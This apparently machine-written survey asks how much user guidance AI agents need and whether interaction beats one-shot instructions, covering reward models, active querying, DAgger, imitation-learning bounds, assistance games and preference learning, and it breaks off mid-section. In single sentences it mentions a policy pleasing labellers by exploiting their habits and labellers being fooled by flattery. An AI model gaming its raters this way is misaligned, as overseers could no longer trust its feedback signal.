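# How much guidance an AI agent needs from its user, and whether ongoing interaction beats instructions given once

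## What counts as guidance, and how its amount is measured

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model with access to a browser and a mailbox. Somebody has to tell the agent what the goal is. The user can explain everything at the start and then leave the agent alone, or keep guiding it while it learns and works. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction have studied both approaches for decades, under names such as reward design, learning from demonstrations, active learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

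The empirical questions in this work are how much guidance an agent needs before its user judges its behaviour good, and whether back-and-forth with the user lowers or raises that amount.

Suppose a woman who runs a small business wants an agent to sort her email into four folders: answer today, read later, receipts and junk. She could write a page of rules. She could label 300 old messages with the right folder and give them to the agent. Or she could give the agent only the folder names and, for six weeks, tell it whenever it misfiles something.

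She is trying to shape the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's current state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Here the state is an incoming message, and the action is putting it in a folder. She will look at only some of the agent's decisions, but she wants all of them to be right, including those about messages that haven't been sent yet. This makes guidance hard to count, because a piece of guidance is more useful when it settles more unseen cases.

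### Forms of guidance

Guidance is anything the user supplies to tell the agent what she wants. It includes instructions, demonstrations, comparisons (she picks the best of two or more pieces of behaviour), corrections and answers to the agent's questions. Demonstrations and corrections look alike, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of good behaviour given independently of anything the agent has done, and a correction as an improved version of a particular imperfect attempt.

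Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to describe all these forms of guidance in the same terms. They assume that the user has a reward function in mind, a rule that scores every possible behaviour by how good it is, and they treat each piece of guidance as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue.

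Some guidance teaches an agent more because the person chose it from a larger set of options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. That choice eliminates every reward function on which walking over the rug is good, but the robot learns nothing about the goal. A demonstrated route eliminates those functions and the ones on which missing the goal or dirtying the rug is good, because the person rejected routes that did these things. But to learn this much from a demonstration, the agent has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions.

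The advantage also depends on how reliably people choose. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) contains a small worked example in which demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when the person chooses reliably, but less informative when the person chooses erratically.

### When the guidance arrives

The form of guidance is separate from its timing. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that people can give any type of feedback interactively. Timing can be measured on a single scale by how often the agent's behaviour can influence what the user supplies next.

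In one-shot specification, the user gives all guidance before the agent learns or acts. The page of rules is one-shot, and so are the 300 labels if she hands them over together. If she instead labels 50 messages, lets the agent retrain, labels another 50 and so on, the same 300 labels become batched guidance, with five chances for the agent's progress to affect the next batch. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a loop of this kind and contrasts it with the usual practice of collecting one large fixed set of labels up front. Continual interaction is at the other extreme, with the user repeatedly responding to what the agent has just done or asked, as in the six weeks of corrections.

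*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls the collection of comparison labels "offline" if they all concern text from the original language model, and "online" if they follow the policy as it changes. The paper's online runs retrained on the accumulated labels 19 times, so "online" often means that labels arrive in many batches rather than through a conversation.

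### Units, and why they disagree

Suppose the rules take her 25 minutes to write and each label takes four seconds. Over the six weeks, she makes 60 corrections at ten seconds each and spends half a minute a day checking the folders for mistakes.

| | Page of rules | 300 labelled messages | Six weeks of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Bits, at most | no clear limit | 600 | about 95 |
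| Her minutes | 25 | 20 | 31 |
| Conversation turns | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Interventions | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The corrections look like far less guidance than the labelled messages when measured in labels or bits, but they take the most time of the three options. Most of that time is spent looking for mistakes, and a study that counts only corrections would miss it.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A choice between two options therefore carries at most one bit and a choice among four at most two, which is how the 600 was calculated. A correction picks one of the three remaining folders, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Answers often carry much less than the maximum. If the agent was already 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average. Answers can also overlap in the information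 they carry. When labellers compare all three pairs among three summaries, the three labels together carry at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, because three summaries have only six possible orders.

Human inconsistency further reduces the information in each label. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four pieces of text, partly because this spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. When the task was to continue a story in a positive tone, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement, so two bits per label is a large overestimate for such data.

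Written instructions are hard to count in labels because one sentence can cover many cases. "Anything from my accountant goes in answer today", for example, settles every message from that sender, past and future. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained the same language model on labelled examples with and without a short written prompt that turned the task into filling in a blank. They then calculated how many extra examples the version without the prompt needed to reach the same accuracy. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, 750 on yes-or-no reading questions, and minus 424 on a test of word meanings, where it lowered accuracy.

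Those numbers come from a small model from 2019, and they measure more than what a person communicated. When Le Scao and Rush replaced the meaningful answer words on the sentence test with random first names, nearly all of the advantage remained. Much of it apparently came from the fill-in-the-blank format, which suited a model trained to fill in blanks.

Time is the fairest common measure of guidance. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls annotation time probably the best measure of annotators' effort, especially when a study compares labels with rules. An OpenAI project on summarising books, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), illustrates why. Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Making three comparisons per passage reduced the time to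 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 minutes for a written summary. A written summary can provide thousands of bits of information, while a comparison provides less than one. Yet reinforcement learning on comparisons worked better than imitating more written summaries, and its lead was clearer when the researchers plotted results against human time. Presumably most of the information in a written summary reflects one person's wording and reveals little about what makes a summary good.

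Which kind of guidance works better can also change with the technology. *Rule Writing or Annotation* (Ngai and Yarowsky, 2000) compared two ways of teaching a program to find noun phrases. Seven students labelled sentences while 17 others wrote rules. The comparison used only the six best rule writers, but labelling still gave better results for the same amount of working time. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) is probably the closest real study to the email example. In it, 37 people who could not program built personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to GPT-4 in plain language, with 15 minutes for each method. The filters were scored by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of removals that were correct with the share of unwanted comments that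 were caught. The plain-language descriptions finished 0.14 ahead of labelling and 0.11 ahead of keyword rules, and on average they came within 5% of their best score in the first five minutes. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show a clean reversal. Still, the amount of guidance in a page of rules depends partly on how well the person or system reading it can understand it.

Measuring guidance in minutes also leaves out how demanding it is to give. Participants in the comment study found labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing descriptions, though as a group they preferred no method over the others. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reports on 144 people who taught either a simulated lunar lander or an image captioner. They rated marking the best part of an attempt as the most demanding kind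 of guidance. Demonstrating was among the easiest, even though it has by far the most possible answers. Choosing the better of two landing videos took longer than flying the lander.

Conversation turns and interventions (times when a person interrupts or corrects a working agent) are the natural units for measuring guidance to language-model agents, because ordinary software logs already record them. Both are crude measures. A turn can be a three-page brief or the word "ok". If the business owner corrects the agent ten times in the first week and once in the sixth, the agent may have improved, or she may have stopped checking its work.

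### From comparisons to a reward model

When people guide a policy by comparing behaviours, a few thousand human choices have to guide far more practice than any person could watch. This is usually done with a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to predict how good a person would find a piece of behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method for language models: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model to run two million practice episodes per training run with at most some tens of thousands of human choices.

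A person's choice only reveals which option was better, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann and colleagues write as follows, with r(A) for the score of behaviour A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the agent sorts the same morning's mail in two ways, and the reward model scores sorting A at 2 and sorting B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the user prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

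Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the user picks B, which the model gave a 27% chance, training moves the two scores closer together or swaps their order. If she picks A, training widens the gap a little. The formula generalises to four options, where the chance of picking one is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Jeon and colleagues use the same expression for every form of guidance, and multiply the scores by a number for the person's reliability. When this number is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it increases, she becomes more likely to pick the better option.

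The formula assumes that all the choices reflect one set of scores, and that people err most often when two options are almost equally good. A labeller who changes her mind halfway through, or who is fooled by the same kind of flattery every time, doesn't fit these assumptions.

### Deciding that a policy is good

A study that counts the guidance an agent needs must also define when the agent has received enough, and researchers do this in several ways.

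The most direct measure is the user's own verdict. Wang and colleagues had each participant label 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" before building a filter, then tested each filter against its maker's labels. More often, other people judge the output, and the result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one policy's output to another's. Win rates suit tasks on which most people agree. On half of the comments in the filter study, however, 75% of participants or fewer agreed with the majority view, so a panel would often have overruled the person the filter was for. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their own win rates came from the same pool of labellers who had trained the model. Those win rates show that the policy learned to please these labellers, but it may have done so by exploiting their habits.

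Many experiments use simulated users instead of people. The researcher can write a reward function, hide it from the agent, use it to answer the agent's queries, and then use it to score the final policy. Ziegler and colleagues did this in one experiment, replacing the human labellers with a classifier of product reviews. A language model can also play the user, with a list of preferences that it reveals when the agent asks. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that simulated users are so common because real people answer late and inconsistently, and need a usable interface. But simulated users don't get tired, and *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that in simulation every item takes equally long to label, whereas the items that are hard for the machine are often hard for people as well.

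Finally, automatic tests check things such as whether a program runs or whether an answer matches a reference. They are easy to run and repeat, but the reference may not be what the user wants. Ngai and Yarowsky measured their systems against an expert-made collection of parsed sentences. Their own annotators scored between 84 and 93 out of 100 against the same collection, which limited how well any program that learned from them could score. The business owner has no expert collection to consult. Her own verdict comes closest to answering the two questions, though she may approve of sorting she has not checked.

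### Three things that "interaction" bundles together

When a study finds that interaction helped, the help can have come from any of three sources, and they need not occur together.

One is guidance about the agent's current behaviour. Many of the 300 old messages teach the agent nothing, because it would have filed them correctly anyway, whereas a correction always addresses a real mistake. The mistakes also change as the policy does, which matters especially with a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels online, while the policy was training, because a reward model trained only on labels of the starting policy's output would end up scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

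Guidance can also come from answers to questions that the agent chooses, which is called active querying. The email agent might notice that it does not know how to sort messages from the bank, and ask about those. The labelling tool in the comment-filter study similarly picked comments that it gave close to a 50% chance of removal. Ngai and Yarowsky trained three models on different parts of the labels and asked people about the sentences on which the models disagreed most. In a simulated run, this roughly halved the data needed for a given accuracy. The saving in people's time is likely to be smaller, because programs tend to choose difficult questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which is about robots, therefore recommends a method for choosing questions that are both informative for the robot and easy for the person to answer.

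The remaining source is a change in the user, who may not know that she wants newsletters kept apart from receipts until she sees them in one folder. Wang and colleagues note that people refine their criteria while they label, and some of their participants found that rewording a description made them think harder about what they wanted to remove. The study's scores could reflect little of this change because the participants had fixed their 100 test labels before they began.

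Experiments can separate these sources, and often do so without the paper pointing it out. The program chose which sentences Ngai and Yarowsky's annotators marked up, but the annotators worked from scratch instead of correcting its output, and they followed a standard that someone else had set. Online collection in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments kept the labels up to date with the policy, but drew the samples at random instead of picking informative ones. A simulated user with a fixed reward function cannot discover a new preference, so an experiment that relies on one may find interaction useless where a real user would have learned a great deal. Interpreting a reported benefit or drawback of interaction therefore requires knowing which of the three sources the study tested: guidance about current behaviour, questions chosen by the agent, or a user finding out what she wants.

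## What theory says about when interaction saves guidance

However clever an agent is, it needs some minimum amount of guidance. Suppose the user has one of N equally likely goals in mind and answers yes-or-no questions about it. There are only 2ᵏ possible series of k answers, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ goals. Identifying the user's goal therefore takes at least log₂ N answers, which means 20 answers for a million goals and 21 for two million.

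Wrong answers raise this minimum. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so identifying one goal among a million takes at least about 38 answers. Real goals are also far more varied. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which would require at least roughly 1,330 answers even if every answer were correct.

Nobody has to answer 1,330 questions before getting help, mainly because agents have prior knowledge. When some goals are likelier than others, the average floor is the entropy, which is the sum over all goals of p × log₂(1/p), where p is the goal's probability. Suppose the agent knows from other users that the goal has a 90% chance of being among 1,000 common ones and a 10% chance of being among the rest of the million. The average floor then drops from 20 answers to 11.4. *Learning to Interactively*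 proposes giving agents this kind of knowledge by training them on many tasks alongside a second agent that knows the task and stands in for the person.

When all goals are equally likely, no conversation can beat a form written in advance. With a million such goals, the user could number them in binary and fill in a form that asks for each of the 20 digits. When some goals are more likely than others, conversation has a small advantage, because it can stop early if the goal is a common one, while the form still needs 20 questions to cover the unusual goals.

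The larger advantage of interaction comes from a limit on what people can answer. The business owner with the email agent can look at a message and say where it belongs, but she can't say whether the seventh digit in a binary encoding of her goal is a one.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose she wants large invoices to go in "answer today". She can't say what amount makes an invoice urgent, but she can judge any particular invoice. The cut-off is between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and the agent has to narrow it down to a 10-dollar band, or 1% of the range.

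An agent that chooses its questions first asks whether a 500-dollar invoice is urgent. If the user says yes, the cut-off is lower, so the agent next asks about 250 dollars. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so seven answers narrow it from 1,000 dollars to 7.81 dollars.

If she labels random old invoices instead, most of the labels add nothing, because once she has called a 600-dollar invoice urgent, a 950-dollar one must be urgent too. After n random labels, the gap between the closest labeled amounts on either side of the cut-off averages about 2/n of the range. Narrowing it to 1% of the range therefore takes around 200 random labels, or 99 evenly spaced ones. The advantage of chosen questions grows with the precision required. Narrowing the gap to one dollar takes ten chosen questions or about 2,000 random labels.

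This is the best case for adaptive questioning, and small changes to the problem can remove the advantage. Suppose the only urgent invoices are from a supplier that always charges between 340 and 350 dollars, and the agent doesn't know this. If it asks about one amount and the user says "no", it has eliminated only one band out of a hundred. A "no" is so likely that the question yields only 0.08 bits on average. Finding the right band takes about 50 questions on average, whatever order the agent asks them in.

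The same thing can happen when urgency depends on two measurements, such as the amount and the age of the invoice. The boundary is then a line on a plane instead of a point on a scale. If the invoices lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. The agent has to ask about every invoice to be sure that none is the exception.

Questions help less when the user's answers are unreliable. A question near the cut-off is the most informative if she answers reliably, but it is also the hardest for her. If she is right 60% of the time, it takes at least 34 answers to get one bit of information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, for learning from demonstrations, the gains from active questioning depend on strong assumptions about which cases occur.

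### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Misfiling one message doesn't change the next message, but in many other tasks an agent's mistake changes what it encounters next. A self-driving car that drifts left gets a different view of the road, and an agent that clicks the wrong link gets a different page. In these tasks, interaction can help in a way that doesn't depend on choosing good questions.

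The simplest way to teach such an agent is to record an expert at work and train the agent to predict the expert's action in each situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and in the situations that the expert encountered, the trained agent takes a wrong action with probability e at each step. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t ruins T − t + 1 steps. The chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most e, so the expected number of ruined steps is at most

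e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the bound as e × T² and point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the demonstrations.
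2. The agent runs its own policy, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new labels join the old ones, and the agent retrains on everything.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best on held-out data is kept as the final one.

The expert's labels now cover the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to. If the agent's error rate in those situations is e, the expected extra loss is at most u × e × T, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

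With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the bound for copying is 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes, one for every step of the run. If the agent never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of mistakes is about 37. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, where a second error can cancel the first, the expected number is about 29. With DAgger and u = 1, it is at most one.

That comparison favors interaction, because e is the error rate in the expert's situations for copying but in the agent's own situations for DAgger. The theorem allows DAgger a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T to find a policy with a low error rate in the agent's situations. At T = 100 and u = 1, that is on the order of 100 rounds, and the expert labels at least 100 states in each. So the result explains why fixed demonstrations can fail, but doesn't establish that DAgger needs less of the expert's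 time. Trials with games and robots have since measured directly whether it does.

### Does the expert's time count by the run or by the label?

For more than a decade, this quadratic growth was the main theoretical argument for interactive teaching. Foster and colleagues showed that the argument is weaker than it looks.

The key step is to count runs that contain any deviation from the expert, instead of counting wrong steps. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the agent passes through the same situations as the expert would until it first deviates. The chance that the agent's choice differs from the expert's somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so fixed demonstrations are enough to estimate it. A run with a deviation loses at most R, the largest total reward a run can earn.

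A small example shows how quickly demonstrations make deviations rare. Suppose the agent has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any candidate that agrees with every demonstration. A candidate that deviates from the expert in at least 10% of runs has at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of agreeing with n demonstrations. After 160 demonstrations, the chance that any such candidate remains is below 5%, regardless of how long each run is.

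Foster and colleagues extend the argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions, by training with logarithmic loss. The agent pays a penalty of log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's actual action. Added up over a run, the penalties equal the log of one over the probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions, so training fits whole runs. Developers of language models train them to predict text in the same way. With n demonstrations, |Π| candidate policies and a failure probability of δ, the agent's shortfall against a deterministic expert is at most

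8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If every step can earn one point, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². This matches the best growth rate earlier work obtained with interaction.

They also prove that no interactive method can do better in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which one wrong action loses at most one point. Even on this problem, every algorithm has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n, whether it copies recordings or queries the expert throughout.

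The quadratic example above is still correct. An agent that errs independently on 1% of steps deviates in 63% of 100-step runs and can do very badly. But the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to train a better agent changes.

However, the result measures the expert's guidance in whole runs, so demonstrating one run counts the same as labeling all 100 states of the agent's run. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead and reach a different conclusion.

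Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates the policy before running it again. After m questions, its shortfall is at most about u × T × log B / m, where B is the number of candidate policies. To compare this with copying, suppose that answering one question takes the expert as much effort as demonstrating C steps. With the effort of answering m questions, the expert could instead demonstrate C × m/T whole runs, for which the bound of Foster and colleagues is about R × T × log B / (C × m). Asking questions has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

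Suppose a run has 100 steps worth one point each, and recovering from a wrong action loses two points. Then R/u is 100/2, or 50. If judging an isolated moment takes five times as long as demonstrating a step, interaction has a guarantee ten times as good for the same amount of time. If recovery loses 50 points instead, R/u is 2 and demonstrations have the better guarantee.

| | Cost per run | Cost per labelled state |
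|---|---|---|
| Price of interaction | A fully labelled run costs the same as a demonstration | One answer costs C times a demonstrated step |
| The expert | Among the candidate policies; deterministic in the main result, with a separate result for experts who vary | Among the candidate policies and deterministic |
| The agent's policy | Shares its parameters across the steps of a run | One of a finite set of policies |
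| Recovery from mistakes | Cheap recovery doesn't rescue interaction | Must be cheap compared with R/C |
| Practice without labels | Costs nothing | Costs nothing |
| Result | No general gain from interaction | Better guarantee for interaction |

So the two results are compatible. Which unit to use depends on how the person spends their time. Someone flying a drone produces hundreds of labelled steps with almost no extra effort, but has to study a frozen frame before saying what to do next. Someone reviewing an agent's expense claims can judge one claim in seconds without filling in all the others.

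Li and Zhang also ran STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks, with trained networks as the experts. When labels for both methods were counted equally, STAGGER often needed far fewer than copying to approach the expert's performance. The gain was smaller on the easier tasks. All four tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Foster and colleagues found exceptions even when guidance is measured by the number of runs. Interaction can help when the agent uses separate parameters for every step. It can also help when the expert's opening move is hard to imitate but a mistake there is easy to repair. An agent that only copies recordings must learn the opening move, while an interactive agent can learn the repair instead. In another example, one state reveals which policy the expert follows, but the expert never visits it. Recordings therefore don't include that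 state, and DAgger doesn't seek it out. An agent that deliberately goes there and asks the expert what to do learns what it needs almost immediately. Foster and colleagues call these constructions somewhat contrived, and nobody has established how common such problems are in practice. They leave open whether interaction brings greater benefits when no candidate policy matches the expert.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

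A user can combine the two methods. Li and Zhang's hybrid algorithm discards every policy that contradicts a set of recorded demonstrations, then asks about individual states as STAGGER does. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of the better method alone, and on some problems the algorithm beats both by a wide margin.

They illustrate this with a path along a cliff. The expert walks along the edge and sometimes drifts onto a safe slope, but knows the way back. A wrong action on the edge is fatal. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where an agent that doesn't know what to do stays stuck until the run ends.

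Copying fails because the expert never enters the rest area, so no demonstration shows how to leave it. A copying agent can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action almost everywhere on the slope. Questioning alone fails because an untrained agent falls off the cliff before it has seen much of the path. The hybrid agent learns from demonstrations to avoid the edge, gets stuck in the rest area once, and asks how to leave.

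With S states and runs of T steps, either method alone still performs badly after about S × T labels. The hybrid matches the expert with roughly S demonstrated steps and a few questions. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, copying did poorly even when the demonstrations covered 80% of the slope.

Li and Zhang designed the cliff to produce this result, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, but the reasoning applies more widely. Guidance given in advance works well for situations that the user can foresee or that come up in her own work. She is less likely to cover situations that arise only from the agent's mistakes.

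### Labels and rounds

The burden of interaction also depends on how many times the user has to come back. Answering 20 questions in one sitting provides as many labels as answering one a day for 20 days, but it interrupts her far less.

The invoice cut-off shows the trade-off between the number of rounds and the number of questions. In one round, the agent must ask about 99 evenly spaced amounts. With a second round, it can ask about nine amounts, learn which tenth of the range contains the cut-off, and then ask about nine more within that tenth.

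| Rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 |

On this problem, batched guidance gets most of the benefit of full interaction, because the second round accounts for 81 of the 92 questions that full interaction saves.

A similar result holds for learning from an expert. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, count labels and rounds separately, and study the harder case in which no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. Their first algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² labels and 1/ε² rounds to bring regret per round, which is how much worse it does on average than the best fixed candidate, down to ε. Their second needs the same order of labels but only about 1/ε rounds. Leaving out constants, a target of 0.05 takes 400 labels with either algorithm, but 400 rounds with the first and 20 with the second.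 Fewer rounds mean more labels per round, so several people can label at once, and slow replies are less of a problem.

### Comparisons that follow the policy

Most theory about demonstrations assumes the expert can show or name the right action. If the expert compares outputs instead, the agent has to choose which pairs to show.

When comparisons are collected offline, the best output may be unlike anything in the fixed set. Online collection can fix this, but Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that it can also waste an enormous number of comparisons.

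In one of their examples there are three possible answers. A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, favours answers whose value relative to a baseline is uncertain. If the baseline is A, and it is uncertain how B and C compare with A, VPO keeps producing B and C. The user then compares B with C, which does not reduce the uncertainty about how either compares with A.

This continues for an exponentially long time with a probability of at least 16%. The exact length depends on the range of possible rewards and on β, the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the range is 1 and β is 0.1, the policy stays at least half a point below the best achievable score for about 11,000 comparisons. Comparing every new answer with one from the original model can also fail. If the original model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the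 user's choice provides almost no information.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove that the total shortfall over T comparisons then grows more slowly than T, at a rate of T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the average shortfall goes to zero. For a small β, halving the average takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts and assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. This setting is very different from that of a language model, where the gains from online labels have to be measured.

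### Putting questions off until they matter

So far the agent has learned first and worked afterwards. If it can do both at once, it may be able to skip some questions.

On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, explained the problem with complete instructions. A reward function written by hand in effect specifies the best behaviour in every circumstance that could arise, and nobody checks all of those circumstances. With feedback, a designer can instead say what the agent should do in particular situations.

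*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two designs. In reward learning, the agent first works out what the person wants and then acts on it. In an assistance game, the person and the agent act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Asking a question is one of the agent's possible actions, so it can do some work, ask, and continue. CHAI (2020), the research centre behind much of this work, describes the flow of preference information from person to machine at runtime as a key characteristic of the assistance-game model.

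An agent that can ask questions at any time can still choose to ask them all first, so being able to ask later can't make its best plan worse. It makes the plan better when some answers turn out not to matter, or when part of the work is the same whatever the answers are.

Suppose an agent books business trips, and its instructions omit 20 details, such as whether the traveller would take a night train if her flight were cancelled. Each detail has a 10% chance of mattering on any one trip. Asking about everything in advance takes 20 questions, while asking only when a detail matters takes two on average. The saving shrinks if the same person keeps travelling. After ten trips the agent has asked about 13 of the questions, and after 50 it has asked nearly all of them. Postponing questions saves the most guidance on tasks that people do once or rarely.

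Interaction also has drawbacks that don't show up in the number of questions. The traveller may be asleep when the flight is cancelled, and two interruptions at bad moments may bother her more than a form with 20 boxes. While the agent waits for her answer, it must avoid closing off options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies only this last difficulty, using a game where the agent acts for a while without any information about its goal and then receives the complete goal in a single message. Until the message arrives, a sensible agent has to keep many possible goals within reach.

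The argument also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and has a correct model of the person. An agent that wrongly believes a detail is unimportant will never ask about it. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to decide when a language-model agent should request one of a limited number of interventions. The interventions come from stronger models or extra computation, so the results don't show how well an agent would judge when to interrupt a person.

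Most early work on assistance games used small grid worlds with around ten possible rewards or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero*. Theory about larger or repeated games is recent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In each round, the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward that follows, so it can't work out what a different response would have earned. The person always knows what she currently wants, as do the users in nearly all the theory above. None of that theory includes the benefit to a user who finds out what she wants by watching the agent work.

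### How much advice prevents irreversible mistakes

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes, which is acceptable only if it can recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, which are states from which the agent can never get back to a good outcome.

Without help, no agent can handle traps reliably. For example, in one possible world, action a earns one point per step, while action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In a second world, their effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap.

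Kosoy adds an advisor to whom the agent can delegate any single decision. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking a best long-term action, but it may otherwise be mediocre. An agent that always delegated would be safe but might achieve very little.

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by how likely it is, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and watches. Either the advisor takes that action, which eliminates the hypotheses under which it never would, or the advisor does something else, which is evidence against the hypothesis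 the agent was following.

The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree, so each delegation tends to reduce the need for more. The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent must consider. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the agent needs about ten times as many delegations, and the share of achievable reward it loses falls to about a tenth.

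To get this protection from instructions alone, a user would have to describe the traps in every state the agent might reach. Kosoy argues that such knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, so it is easier to supply case by case.

The theorem is about growth rates, and its bound on lost reward is loose even for a small problem. With ten hypotheses, four possible actions and an advisor who takes a best action a tenth of the time, the bound only becomes meaningful at horizons above about 32 million steps, assuming the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The proof also requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and an advisor who never makes a fatal mistake, a condition that a careful but occasionally wrong human doesn't meet.

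## Training agents in games and on robots: how many human judgments were needed

Games and simulated robots are convenient for measuring how many human judgments an agent needs, because the software records a true score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, have people guide it instead, and use the score afterwards to check how well it did.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to teach agents far more complex behaviour than earlier work with human feedback had. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was interested in tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as making a one-legged robot do backflips. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means practising by trial and error to raise a score. This took hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much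 for people to grade, so the team asked people about a small sample and trained a reward model to grade the rest.

### A loop with three parts

The system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent practised, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the score that the reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called them equal, or said she couldn't tell.
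3. The reward model retrained on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula with an allowance for random answers 10% of the time.

The team made sure the comparisons were the agent's only source of information about the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also hid the signal that an attempt had ended, because if a simulation stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can infer that falling is bad.

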